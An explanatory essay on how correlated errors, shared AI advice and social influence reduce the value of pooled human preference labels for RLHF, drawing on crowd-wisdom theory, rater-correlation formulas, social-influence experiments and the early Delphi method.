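# Shared AI advice, social influence and the wisdom of crowds in rater pools

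## Why a label pooled from many raters can be better than one rater's

Companies that build AI models pay people to judge what the models write. In a typical task, a rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. That choice is a label, and so is the combined choice of several raters who judged the same pair. Developers then train on the labels. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they start with a language model that can already follow instructions and collect raters' preferences between answers. They then train a second model, the reward model, to give higher scores to the kinds of answers that raters preferred. (They usually use the Bradley-Terry formula to convert the difference between two scores into the probability that a rater prefers one answer to the other.) Finally, they train the language model to write answers that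 score well. A mistake that many raters share can therefore affect the reward model's scores and, through them, the language model's behaviour.

Outsiders can rarely check how the labels were produced. According to the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, as of 2026 no open model has come with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Many new teams skip human data and use AI feedback or existing reward models.

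Any one rater can get tired, misread a question or have odd tastes. A developer can therefore ask several raters and combine their labels by averaging scores or taking a majority vote on choices. Even when only one rater sees each pair of answers, the reward model in effect pools the raters' judgments later, because it has to fit a single scoring rule to everybody's choices. How much pooling helps depends on how the raters' errors are related. The case considered here is a pool of raters who work alone and never see each other's labels, but who can all ask the same AI model about an item before answering.

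### How errors cancel

The standard illustration comes from a livestock show in Plymouth, England, where visitors paid sixpence to guess what an ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing. The statistician Francis Galton borrowed the entry cards and analysed the 787 usable ones in *Vox Populi* (1907). Some of the competitors were butchers and farmers, and others probably knew little that would help them guess. Galton thought the material excellent partly because the judgments were "uninfluenced by oratory".

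Galton reported that the median guess of an ox's weight was 1,207 lb and the true weight was 1,198 lb. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, checked the worksheets and corrected these figures to 1,208 lb and 1,197 lb. The mean guess was also 1,197 lb, so the crowd's average had no error.

The individual guesses had a standard deviation of about 62 lb, so a typical competitor was far off, but the guesses that were too high offset those that were too low. Some luck also helped, because even with no overall bias, the mean of 787 independent guesses with that spread would typically miss by about 2 lb (62 divided by the square root of 787).

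In 1785 the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet published a result for choices between two options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives it in modern form. It assumes that one option is correct, that each voter has the same probability, above one half, of choosing it, and that whether one voter is right is independent of whether the others are. Under these assumptions, a majority vote is more likely to be right as the (odd) number of voters grows, and the probability approaches 1.

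Pooling labels from even a few raters can improve accuracy substantially. If three raters are each independently right 70 percent of the time, the probability that all three or exactly two are right, and so that the majority is right, is 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784. With five raters the figure is 0.837, and with eleven it is 0.922. But on a trick question where each rater has only a 40 percent chance of being right, adding raters makes a wrong majority more likely.

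For numerical estimates, an exact accounting of the gain exists under the name of the diversity prediction theorem. Page (2016), in *Diversity Bonuses*, writes it as crowd error = average error − diversity. Rearranged, with "collective error" for the error of the crowd:

average individual error = collective error + diversity

Individual error is the squared distance between one rater's estimate and the truth, and the theorem averages it over the group. Collective error is the squared distance between the group's average estimate and the truth. Diversity is the variance of the estimates around that average.

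If the true value is 100 and the estimates are 60, 90, 120 and 150, the squared errors are 1,600, 100, 400 and 2,500, which average 1,150. The group's average estimate is 105, so the collective error is 5² = 25. The estimates lie 45, 15, 15 and 45 away from 105, and the average of those squared distances, the diversity, is 1,125. The average individual error always equals the collective error plus the diversity, which here is 1,150 = 25 + 1,125. In Galton's data the collective error was zero, so the diversity equalled the average individual error.

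The theorem does not support the conclusion that a pool should seek out diversity. The LessWrong post *Collective Error = Average Individual Error* points out that the theorem is a rearrangement of the bias-variance decomposition, a standard piece of statistical algebra. It holds for any set of numbers, including numbers that raters copied from one another. If the four estimates were 20, 70, 140 and 190, diversity would rise from 1,125 to 4,225, average individual error would rise by the same amount, and the collective error would still be 25. If each of the original raters instead moved halfway towards 105, their average individual error would fall to about 306, but the collective error would again be 25. Since 2011, experimenters have been testing whether this happens when people see one another's estimates.

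### What independence means

Condorcet's theorem and the expectation that a large crowd's errors will mostly cancel both depend on the raters being independent. This means that, given the correct answer, knowing one rater's error doesn't help you predict another's.

The words "given the correct answer" are needed because competent raters often agree simply because they are right. Suppose answers A and B are equally likely to be the better one, and each rater is right 90 percent of the time. Even if the raters' errors are independent, learning that one rater picked A raises the chance that a second also picked A from 50 to 82 percent. But if B is the better answer and one rater has mistakenly picked A, the chance that an independent second rater makes the same mistake is still 10 percent. If that chance is 40 percent, their errors are correlated.

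Diversity, the spread of the estimates, is one of three properties of a pool that are easy to confuse with independence. Suppose that the truth is 100 and that every rater starts from the same source, which is 40 too high on this item, and then adds a large error of their own. Their estimates might be 90, 120, 160 and 190. These are widely spread, but their average is 140, which still contains the source's full error. Four careful raters with unrelated errors might instead answer 98, 99, 101 and 103, with almost no spread. The estimates for a single item can't show whether raters are independent, because independence concerns how their errors vary together across many items. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry uses "diversity" differently, to mean that people draw on different information and ways of reasoning, which does tend to make their judgments less correlated.

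Disagreement is also a poor guide to a pool's quality. In *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) considered an ideal panel of 20 independent advisers who are each right 90 percent of the time. They calculated that the majority is right in more than 99.999 percent of cases, yet at least two advisers end up on each side about 61 percent of the time. Disagreement can also occur in a poor pool. If 50 raters copy one website and 50 copy another, the pool may split evenly even though it contains only two opinions.

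Agreement can mislead in the same way. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine AI models classify the logical relation between pairs of sentences, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 human annotators. On the 319 items where all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time. Independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02 percent of such items.

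The most important confusion in rating work is between being independent and not having talked. Raters who never communicate can still have correlated errors because something else influenced them all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry lists such influences, including shared evidence, shared concepts and methods, and even the heat or noise in the room. In *Impact of correlated information on pioneering decisions*, Stickler, Ott and colleagues (2023) modelled perfectly rational observers who exchange no information but sometimes see the same piece of evidence. The first of them to decide was less accurate than an observer working alone, though equally confident. Conversely, two raters who chat all day about football may still judge their items independently.

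The tools people use are also among the common causes that make their judgments alike. Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, modeled mathematically why experts' judgments resemble one another. In their model, each expert's judgment is a weighted average of the available cues plus random noise. Two experts' judgments are more alike when the cues are correlated and when the experts weight them similarly, and less alike when the judgments are noisier. Broomell and Budescu also quote the decision theorist Robert Winkler's 1981 remark that experts "may use similar aids (e.g., statistical procedures)". An AI model that every rater can consult is such an aid, and having raters work separately does not remove its influence.

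### What correlated errors cost

The cost has a simple formula. Let each of n raters make an error with variance σ², and let the errors of any two raters have correlation ρ. The variance of the average error then has two sources: the n individual variances, and the n(n − 1) covariances between raters, each equal to ρσ². Add them up and divide by n²:

variance of the average = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

When ρ = 0, this is σ²/n, which shrinks towards zero as the pool grows. When ρ is positive, only the second part shrinks, and the first part, ρσ², stays the same however many raters the developer hires.

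Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, turned this loss into a more intuitive number. They worked out how many independent sources would be as precise as a given set of dependent ones. When every pair has the same correlation, the answer is the effective number of raters:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

At a correlation of ρ = 0.1, 100 raters are equivalent to about 9 independent raters (100/10.9). At ρ = 0.5, 5 raters are equivalent to about 1.7 (5/3). As the number of raters grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, so no pool at ρ = 0.1 is equivalent to more than 10 independent raters. Clemen and Winkler called these upper limits "remarkably low".

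| Raters in the pool | Worth at ρ = 0.01 | Worth at ρ = 0.1 | Worth at ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.8 | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 50.3 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 91.0 | 9.9 | 2.0 |
| No limit | 100 | 10 | 2 |

Small correlations between raters' errors do the most harm in large pools. If the errors in Galton's crowd had been correlated at 0.01, too little for anyone at the show to notice, the mean of the 787 guesses would have been about as accurate as the mean of 89 independent ones, and it would typically have missed by between 6 and 7 lb instead of 2.

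Broomell and Budescu collect some figures that bear on the size of ρ among human experts. Thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast the magazine's advertising pages from the same five pieces of information, and their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. Studies of sports, economic and medical forecasting found values between 0.76 and 0.97. Not all of these figures can be used as ρ in the formula above. The *Time* figure is a correlation between forecasts, which are correlated partly because forecasters know something about the truth. The correlation between their errors could be a good deal lower.

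Kohli offers an estimate closer to rating work. For the same sentence pairs, ten human labels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, depending on the dataset, which implies an error correlation of roughly 0.08 to 0.16. The nine AI judges were worth only 2.2 to 2.5. The true human correlation may well be higher. Kohli sampled labels from the overall distribution of answers to each item, treating the annotators as interchangeable, so the estimate reflects only people's tendency to go wrong on the same items and misses links between particular annotators, such as two who trained together. The "correct" answer was also the annotators' own majority, so a mistake that most of them made would not count as an error.

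The effective number measures only the precision of an average. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested ten AI judges (five models with two styles of prompt each) on pairs of answers where the better one was known. The average error correlation was 0.21, which makes the ten worth about 3.5 independent judges. The paper warns that this figure does not predict how often the majority will be right, or mean that three or four of the judges could replace the ten. For example, a panel of three leading models was worth only 1.4 independent judges, while a mixed panel of eleven strong and weak models was worth 3.8. The small panel's majority was still right more often, 93.3 percent of the time against 91.5, because its members were much more accurate individually. Losing independence makes a pooled label less reliable, but a large enough gain in the raters' own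 accuracy can outweigh that loss.

### Random error and shared bias

So far the errors have had no overall direction. Raters may also lean the same way on a whole class of items, for example by giving long answers more credit than they deserve. The effective number leaves such a bias out entirely. A formula in a set of slides by Page puts the pieces together for the expected squared error of a group's average:

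bias² + variance/n + ((n − 1)/n) × covariance

Here the bias and variance are averages over raters, and the covariance is an average over pairs of raters. Suppose raters score long answers 10 points too high on average, and their individual errors around this have a standard deviation of 20 points and a correlation of 0.1. The variance is then 400 and the covariance 40. A single rater has an expected squared error of 500. Averaging ten raters reduces it to 176, and averaging a hundred reduces it to about 144. With an infinite pool it would still be 140, of which 100 comes from the bias and 40 from the correlated errors.

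On a single item, the bias and the correlated errors are indistinguishable, since both shift the whole pool in one direction. The bias recurs across items, so a developer who has trusted answers for some of them can measure it and subtract it. Correlated errors vary in direction from item to item, so they may average out over a thousand items while still making each label less accurate.

Majority votes have a similar ceiling. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that Condorcet's independence assumption holds only if the truth itself is the last thing that influenced all the votes. Jurors in a courtroom have also all heard the same witnesses, so if the witnesses lied convincingly, adding jurors does not help. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, as the group grows, the chance of a correct majority approaches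 the chance that the shared circumstances favour the truth, plus half the chance that they favour neither side. If the material the raters see points most of them the right way on 85 percent of items and the wrong way on the other 15, the majority in an unlimited pool will be right on 85 percent.

Some correlation between raters' errors is harmless if the pool is large enough. Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, proved that a suitable voting rule still converges on the correct answer as long as the average covariance between voters becomes small as the population grows. For example, if each rater's errors have a correlation of 0.5 with those of ten friends and none with anyone else's, a thousand raters are worth about 167 independent ones, and ten thousand are worth about 1,667. The correlation cuts the pool's effective size to about a sixth, but adding raters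 still helps.

The influence of a source that the whole pool uses does not shrink in this way as the pool grows. If new raters rely on it as much as the existing ones do, every new pair is as correlated as the existing pairs, and the average covariance stays the same. Accuracy can then fall rather than just level off. In a model that Orzechowski, Sienkiewicz and colleagues re-ran in *When the crowd gets it wrong* (2025), groups with too many followers of one shared cue became less accurate as they grew beyond a certain size.

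## What happens when people see one another's estimates

Much of what researchers know about groups that lose their independence comes from experiments in which people see one another's answers, although the raters considered here never see one another's labels. In a typical experiment, people estimate a number, learn what others estimated, and may then revise their estimates. The experimenters know the true number, so they can check whether the group's average improved.

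### The Zurich experiment

*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment with 144 students at ETH Zurich, a Swiss university. In each of 12 sessions, 12 students sat in separate cubicles, where they could not talk or look anything up, and answered six questions about Switzerland. They estimated the country's population density, the length of its border with Italy, how many inhabitants Zurich gained in 2006, and how many murders, rapes and assaults the Swiss authorities registered that year.

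The students answered each question five times. On two questions they saw no one else's estimates between rounds. On another two they saw the group's average from the previous round, and on the other two they saw everyone's estimates from all previous rounds. The pairing of questions with conditions varied at random between sessions, so four groups answered each question under each condition.

The students earned 1.40 Swiss francs for an estimate within 10 percent of the truth, 0.70 for one within 20 percent, and 0.35 for one within 40 percent. They were paid for all five rounds and learned the right answer only after the fifth. Nobody could earn more by agreeing with the others or by misleading them, so the only good reason to change an estimate was thinking that the others might know something.

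Many students had trouble with the order of magnitude, which skewed the estimates. Switzerland registered 198 murders in 2006. The median first estimate was 170, but a few very high guesses pulled the ordinary average up to 838. Across all six questions, the average was closer to the truth than an individual's first estimate in only 21 percent of cases. Lorenz and colleagues therefore worked with the logarithms of the estimates, which amounts to using the geometric mean as the group's answer (174 for the murders). On the logarithmic scale, the average was closer than the individual's estimate in 77 percent of cases, so the crowd had some wisdom that social influence could undermine.

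When students saw other people's estimates, the diversity of the group's estimates fell steeply over the five rounds, but the group's collective error did not fall significantly. Lorenz and colleagues called this the social influence effect. Diversity and collective error both stayed about the same when students did not see other people's estimates.

Suppose the four people in the earlier example, who estimated 60, 90, 120 and 150 for a true value of 100, see one another's numbers and revise them to 102, 104, 106 and 108. The average is still 105, so the collective error is still 25. Diversity drops from 1,125 to 5, and the average individual error drops from 1,150 to 30.

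### The truth at the edge of the range

In the example, the truth lay between the two middle estimates before the revision, but lies below all four after it. Treating the original estimates as independent gives an average of 105 with a standard error of about 19. The same calculation on the revised estimates gives 105 with a standard error of about 1.3, so the truth is almost four standard errors below the average. The average is no worse than before, but the smaller standard error makes it look much more precise than it is.

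Lorenz and colleagues called this the range reduction effect and measured it with a wisdom-of-crowd indicator. The indicator is the largest number i for which the truth lies between the i-th lowest and the i-th highest estimates. In a group of 12, it is 6 if the truth lies between the sixth and seventh estimates, 5 if the truth lies outside those two but within the middle four, and so on down to 0 if the truth lies outside the whole range. In the four-person example, the indicator falls from 2, its highest possible value, to 0 after the revision.

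In Zurich, the indicator was about one unit lower when students saw others' estimates, so an observer would have had to include about one more estimate on each side to be sure of enclosing the truth. The drop was larger for groups that saw only the average than for groups that saw every estimate.

The range reduction effect is not really separate evidence of harm. If a group's average is somewhat wrong and doesn't move while the estimates close in on it, the truth has to end up nearer the edge of their range. The indicator does measure how badly the group would mislead an outsider who used the spread of answers to judge where the truth might be.

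The students also rated their confidence on a six-point scale after their first and last estimates. Confidence rose substantially more among those who had seen others' estimates than in the control condition. An outsider would therefore find close agreement and high confidence in such a group, two common signs of a reliable answer, although the group's answer had hardly improved.

Lorenz and colleagues qualify these findings by reporting that the collective error fell slightly under social influence, especially when students saw the average. This was the arithmetic mean, which the highest guesses had inflated, whereas the geometric mean of the first estimates was too low on all six questions. Seeing the inflated average therefore moved most students' estimates up towards the truth. On questions that people tend to overestimate, it could have moved their estimates away from the truth.

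The harm was also smaller on easier questions and among more confident students. Groups in the control condition seem to have started out more diverse, perhaps because students who expected others to see their estimates avoided extreme ones. If so, social influence began before students saw any estimates. Lorenz and colleagues also removed four estimates as "fun moves", such as absurdly high guesses entered to see how much the average would rise.

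### Farrell's objection

Farrell (2011) replied within months with a reanalysis of the same data, *Social influence benefits the wisdom of individuals in the crowd*. Individual students had become more accurate after seeing others' estimates, and so earned more. On this reading, their higher confidence accompanied a real improvement.

In the four-person example, the estimates 60, 90, 120 and 150 would have earned a total of 2.45 francs under the Zurich payment rules. The revised estimates would have earned 5.60 francs, because all four are within 10 percent of the truth.

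Rauhut, Lorenz and colleagues (2011), in *Reply to Farrell*, answered that the individual gain follows from arithmetic. By the diversity prediction theorem, if diversity falls and collective error stays the same, average individual error must fall by the same amount as diversity. The students' gain is therefore not evidence that the group learned anything about Swiss crime. They also pointed out that students found out their earnings only after giving their final confidence ratings, so the earnings could not have caused the higher confidence.

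Both sides are right about the data but disagree about who will use the estimates. People who have to act on their own estimates benefit from seeing other people's first. But someone who averages all the estimates gains nothing if the average doesn't change, and can no longer use the spread to judge how far off the average might be. This is the position of a developer who combines several raters' labels on each item. If only one rater labels each item, improving individual accuracy does improve the label.

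The theorem does not settle whether the average must stay the same, however. Later experimenters studied when influence moves the average and in which direction.

### Whom people hear from

A model published by the statistician Morris DeGroot in 1974 gives a way to predict this. Each person starts with their own estimate, sees those of some other people, and revises:

new estimate = α × own estimate + (1 − α) × average of the estimates seen

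Here α is the weight people give their own estimates. If everyone has the same α and the same number of connections, the upward and downward revisions cancel, so the group's average does not change and after many rounds everyone converges on it. But the average shifts if some people have more influence than others. A person can gain influence because many others see their estimate, or by keeping their own estimate while others revise theirs.

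Suppose that in the group with estimates of 60, 90, 120 and 150, the person who said 90 keeps that estimate and the others move halfway to the average of 105. The new average is about 103, and the collective error falls from 25 to about 10. If the person who said 150 is the one who doesn't move, the average rises to about 111 and the collective error to about 113. Influence therefore helps if the people who are nearly right change their estimates least.

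Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, tested this online. People looked at pictures and estimated, for example, the calories in a meal, the number of sweets in a jar, or the percentage of a crowd wearing hats. Payment depended on accuracy, and an exactly correct answer earned $2.50. People first answered alone, then revised twice, each time after seeing the average answer of the people connected to them.

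Each of the 13 trials had two networks of 40 people. In the decentralized network, everyone had four connections. In the centralized network, one randomly chosen person was connected to all 39 others, who had no other connections. The screens looked the same in both networks, so those 39 people could not tell that the "average" they saw was one person's answer. Another 320 people, in eight control groups, revised their answers without seeing anyone else's.

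*The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018), a doctoral thesis that includes the experiment, reports that the spread of the estimates (their standard deviation) shrank by 43 percent in the decentralized networks, much as in Zurich. Unlike in Zurich, the groups also became more accurate. The average individual error fell by 23 percent, the error of the group's median by 12 percent, and the error of its mean by 10 percent. The mean improved in 12 of the 13 trials. In the control groups, individual error fell by only 3 percent, and neither the mean nor the median changed significantly, so having time to think again does not explain the gains.

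The likely reason, as in the model, is that people whose first answers were further off made larger revisions (a correlation of 0.41). Becker still found a correlation of 0.25 after holding constant people's distance from their neighbours' average, which could have been larger for inaccurate people and given them further to move. In the decentralized networks, the groups where this pattern was stronger also had the largest improvements in their means. The thesis cites a reanalysis of the Zurich data in which Madirolas and de Polavieja also found that students whose estimates were closer to the truth revised them less.

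In the star networks, the spread of estimates shrank by almost as much, 42 percent, but on average the groups became neither more nor less accurate. The error of the group's mean fell by 43 percent when the central person's first answer pulled the group towards the truth, and rose by 19 percent when it pulled the group the other way. The gap between the central person's answer and the group's first average strongly predicted the group's movement, with a correlation of 0.92. The central people were ordinary participants picked at random, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when everyone hears from a source, possibly an AI model, that is much more accurate than they are.

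Becker used simulations based on the earlier data to argue that the Zurich groups showed no improvement because the study was too small to detect it. That is possible, since the groups had 12 members each and the expected improvement is modest. But a later, larger experiment, described below, also found no reliable improvement.

### Where the estimates start

In *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, Centola (2022) treats centralization as the key network property governing the wisdom of the crowd, which suggests keeping everyone's influence equal. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) argue in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* that this is good advice only for some questions.

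In their model, the group's final answer is a weighted average of one influential person's estimate, with weight ω, and the plain average of everyone's estimates, with weight 1 − ω. It equals the plain average when ω is 0 and the influential person's estimate when ω is 1.

A high ω makes the final answer less precise, even if the first estimates are independent. The answer is only as precise as an average of estimates whose errors have a correlation of ω². If one person in a group of 50 has ω = 1/3, that correlation is 1/9, and the final answer is about as precise as the average of 8 independent estimates. Adding more people can never raise that number above 9.

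The case for giving everyone equal influence is weaker when the plain average is itself a poor answer, as it was for the Swiss murders. In a very skewed distribution, a few wild guesses dominate the average. A person picked at random is unlikely to have made one of them, so giving that person extra weight usually moves the group's estimate in the right direction.

Almaatouq and colleagues tested the idea on data from four earlier experiments, including those in Zurich and on Becker's networks, with 2,885 participants and 687 group estimates. For each question they measured whether a skewed, long-tailed curve (a log-normal distribution) or a symmetrical bell curve fitted the first estimates better. The better the long-tailed curve fitted, the more likely a group was to improve after its members had influenced one another. Centralized groups had the lower error on questions where the long-tailed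 curve fitted better, and decentralized groups had the lower error on the rest. They counted a group's average before any contact as the most decentralized case, because even in a network of equal connections some people are more stubborn or persuasive than others.

Two features of this result make it a weaker reason to give one person more influence. The first is its measure of success. The theoretical part of the study is about how often a centralized group comes closer to the truth, and Almaatouq and colleagues note that the ranking can change with another measure of error. Suppose that five people estimate a true value of 100 as 50, 80, 120, 150 and 1,100, for an average of 300. If one of them, picked at random, gets extra weight with ω = 1/3, the final answer improves to between 217 and 250 in four cases out of five, but jumps to 567 in the fifth. The group usually gets closer to the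 truth, yet its average squared error rises from 40,000 to about 58,000.

The example also compares influence with a weak alternative. The median of the five estimates is 120, which is better than any answer that extra influence produces. Someone who collects independent estimates and expects wild guesses can take the median without giving anyone extra influence.

Mavrodiev, Tessone and Schweitzer (2012), in *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds*, had already suggested that the starting point matters. Schweitzer was also one of the Zurich experimenters. They simulated 100 people who see the group's ordinary average, and whose estimates change continuously according to a simple rule:

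change = α × (group average − current estimate) + β × (first estimate − current estimate) + a little noise

In this rule, α is the strength of social influence, and β is how strongly people hold on to their first estimates. As in Zurich, the simulated estimates were skewed, and the geometric mean served as the group's answer. Because the ordinary average of a skewed set of numbers is higher than the geometric mean, people who move towards the average raise the geometric mean. For example, estimates of 10, 100 and 1,000 have a geometric mean of 100 and an average of 370. If all three people move halfway to 370, the geometric mean rises to about 313. The group then appears to have learned a great deal if the true value is 300, although the same shift would have made an exactly correct answer wrong if the true value were 100.

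In the simulations, influence nearly always helped when the group's answer started at about 40 percent of the true value. When the answer started about 15 percent too high, any influence made it worse. When it started about 10 percent too low, moderate influence helped, but strong influence carried the group past the truth. Mavrodiev and colleagues concluded that it makes little sense to ask whether influence is good or bad in itself. They say the Zurich groups' collective error increased, but Lorenz and colleagues reported a slight decline. The upward drag in Mavrodiev's model fits that decline well, since the Zurich groups started too low. However, the simulated people are no more stubborn when they are right, so the model cannot produce the kind of improvement seen in the decentralized networks.

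In *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence*, Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát (2020) tested these ideas on a larger scale and registered their hypotheses in advance. They recruited 4,000 people online and divided them into 200 groups of 20, each answering one of ten questions. Half the groups exchanged only numbers and revised their estimates four times. The other half discussed the question in a chat room for three minutes.

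In data from earlier experiments, exchanging estimates made the group's average more accurate in 61 percent of cases. In the new experiment it did so in only 45 percent, which is not statistically distinguishable from 50 percent. With 100 groups, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so chance alone would not easily explain the drop from 61 percent. The choice of questions may explain it. As before, groups tended to improve when their more accurate members were more stubborn. Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát suggest that something about the new questions may have weakened the link between being confident and being right, but they don't draw a conclusion. The 10 percent gain in the decentralized networks is therefore better treated as a possible result than as one a developer should expect.

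Discussion improved the average in 54 percent of groups, also close to chance, but here the starting estimates made a clear difference. The researchers counted how many people's estimates were on the same side of the group's average as the truth. (In the example with the guess of 1,100, the average is 300 and four of the five people are on the truth's side of it.) Discussion improved the average in 69 percent of groups where most people were on the truth's side, and in 40 percent of groups where most were on the other side. Which side the majority was on mattered less in groups that exchanged only numbers.

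This seems to be because a discussion works like a star network with the most talkative member at the centre. Groups were more likely to improve when that member's first estimate was on the same side of the group's average as the truth. Talkative people were no more accurate than quiet ones, so whether the most talkative member pulled the group towards the truth depended largely on how many members started on that side.

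### Whether people answer before they look

In all the experiments described so far, people gave their own answer before they saw anyone else's. On websites that display ratings, people often see earlier ratings before giving their own. Frey and van de Rijt (2021) studied this situation in *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making*.

A simplified case shows why the order matters. Suppose 11 people vote one after another between two answers, and each would be right 70 percent of the time alone. If they vote independently, the majority is right 92 percent of the time. Now suppose each person sees the earlier votes and follows the leading answer whenever it is at least two votes ahead. If the first two people are both wrong, which happens 9 percent of the time, everyone after them is wrong too. The average voter is now right about 80 percent of the time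 instead of 70, because there is usually a correct lead to follow. But the majority is right only about 84 percent of the time, because most of the votes copy earlier ones and add no new information.

*When the wisdom of the crowd turns negative* (2020), a news summary from the European University Institute, describes an experiment by Frey and van de Rijt in which groups of 10 to 14 people answered 30 two-option questions. In one condition people could see how often earlier participants had chosen each option, and in the other they could not. The main analysis used the 25 questions that most people got right alone. The session counts in the paper's appendix add up to 179 correct majorities out of 200 when people voted independently, and 160 out of 200 when they could see the earlier votes. None of the eight sessions produced more correct majorities when people could see earlier votes than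 when they could not, although individual votes were more accurate when they could.

Adding voters helped only on some questions. In an online version with groups of up to 100, early mistakes on easy questions eventually disappeared, but on difficult questions a wrong majority could last to the end. Frey and van de Rijt explain the difference with a mathematical model. If 70 percent of people would be right on their own, then at a fairly high level of influence a long sequence of votes settles on the correct answer. If only 60 percent would be right, a few unlucky early votes at the same level of influence can instead lead the group to settle with just 19 percent of votes correct.

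On questions that most people get wrong, copying earlier votes can make the majority more likely to be right. Independent groups of 100 reached a correct majority on 9 percent of such questions, compared with 30 percent for groups that could see earlier votes. The laboratory groups showed a similar but less certain difference, and the online groups of 15 showed none. Frey and van de Rijt did not design the experiments to test this, and few of their questions were ones that most people got wrong.

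Seeing others' votes need not harm a group's decision if people vote independently first. Frey and van de Rijt refer to earlier experiments in which people voted independently, saw the others' votes and could then revise their own, which improved the group's decision. *Social Influence Strengthens Crowd Wisdom Under Voting*, a 2018 simulation study, reached the conclusion stated in its title. So the same information can help a group when people see it after forming a view, and hurt it when they see it before.

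*Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale* (Simoiu, Sumanth and colleagues, 2019) compared several ways of showing people others' answers, across a far wider range of questions. Its 1,707 participants answered up to 1,000 questions on 50 topics, from the age of celebrities to the breed of a dog in a photo. Some people answered alone. The others first saw either the three most recent answers, three answers from the most confident earlier participants, or the current consensus. The consensus was the median so far for numerical questions and a list of the three most popular options for multiple-choice questions.

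Simoiu and colleagues scored each crowd by comparing its answer with those of individuals who had worked alone. On numerical questions, a crowd of independent people did better than 66 percent of individuals on average, and a crowd that had seen the consensus did better than 63 percent. On multiple-choice questions, the figures were 60 and 57 percent. Independent crowds got 72 percent of the multiple-choice questions right, compared with 67 percent for crowds that had seen the consensus. Seeing recent or confident answers did not significantly change how crowds ranked against individuals.

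Showing people the consensus did harm mainly after a bad start. The first three people on each question saw no one else's answers, so whether a crowd started well or badly was a matter of luck. After a bad start, crowds that saw the consensus did not recover, but crowds that saw only recent or confident answers did. People relied heavily on the consensus even though the screen showed how many answers it was based on.

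On numerical questions, however, the crowd's average relative error was lower with the consensus (0.19) than without it (0.22), and lower still in the other two conditions. A few questions with very large errors could explain the discrepancy, because they weigh heavily in an average error but count no more than any other question in an average ranking. Seeing other people's estimates may prevent very large errors while making the crowd slightly less accurate on a typical question.

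### When influence helps and when it harms

Conditions are most favourable when people answer alone first, have roughly equal influence afterwards, and hold on more firmly to answers that are right. A developer can have people answer first and can limit any one person's influence, but whether the people who are right are also the most stubborn depends on the question. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* reports laboratory tests of an anonymous procedure, similar to the Delphi method, in which people exchange and revise answers. The groups' final accuracy depended strongly on how "tricky" a question was, meaning how likely people were to answer it confidently but wrongly. On tricky questions, the stubborn people may be the ones who are wrong. Most of the learning came from people who had admitted to being undecided.

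When one person has more influence than the others, the group's accuracy depends more on that person's. This is likely to help if that person is unusually accurate, or if a few wild guesses have distorted the average. Raters who compare two answers or score them on a short scale can't distort the average as badly, however, because the options limit how extreme their answers can be. The benefit that Almaatouq and colleagues found for skewed estimates is therefore unlikely to carry over to most labels. The experiments with two-option questions are closer to what raters do, and the main danger in those experiments was seeing a verdict before forming one's own.

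Influence can also help when the group would otherwise be wrong, as on the hardest questions in Frey and van de Rijt's experiments, but it is hard to know in advance which questions those are. People's first answers give some indication, because they show how skewed the estimates are and how evenly opinion is divided. Almaatouq and colleagues also note that similar tasks tend to produce similar patterns of first estimates. Once people revise their first answers, this information is lost unless someone recorded them.

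## The Delphi method and what its safeguards protect against

In a Delphi study, the organisers put the same written questions to every member of a panel. Each member first answers alone, and the organisers keep these first answers. They then show the panel an anonymous summary of the answers and invite everyone to answer again. After several rounds, they usually take the median of the final answers as the panel's answer. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that worked for the US Air Force, developed the method around 1950 for questions that experts could answer only with informed opinion. They wanted experts to learn from one another without the pressures of a meeting.

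The method later spread beyond the military. Medicine has been its biggest user since the 1980s, for example in writing clinical practice guidelines, according to *RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels* (Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues, 2023). Health researchers have often added in-person discussions, and call the result a "modified Delphi".

### The first panels

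In one early panel, seven experts considered a Soviet attack on the United States. They had to choose which industries to target and estimate how many atomic bombs it would take to cut munitions output by a given amount. The study stayed secret for about ten years, until Dalkey and Helmer described it publicly in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (1963). They described the aim as "the most reliable opinion consensus" of a group of experts.

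According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, the panel consisted of four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. Their first estimates ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs. According to Brown's *Delphi Process* (1968), the experts answered five questionnaires, about a week apart. After the first, the organisers interviewed each expert about the reasoning behind the estimate and how it broke down by industry. After the third, they held more interviews to clear up ambiguities.

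By the end, the estimates ranged from 167 to 360 bombs, so the highest was about twice the lowest, compared with a hundred times at the start. (Brown gives the final ratio as about 3 to 1.) The experts agreed much less on where to drop the bombs, and steel was the only industry they all included. Nobody could check the number, so the study showed that the procedure could produce agreement, but not that it could produce correct answers.

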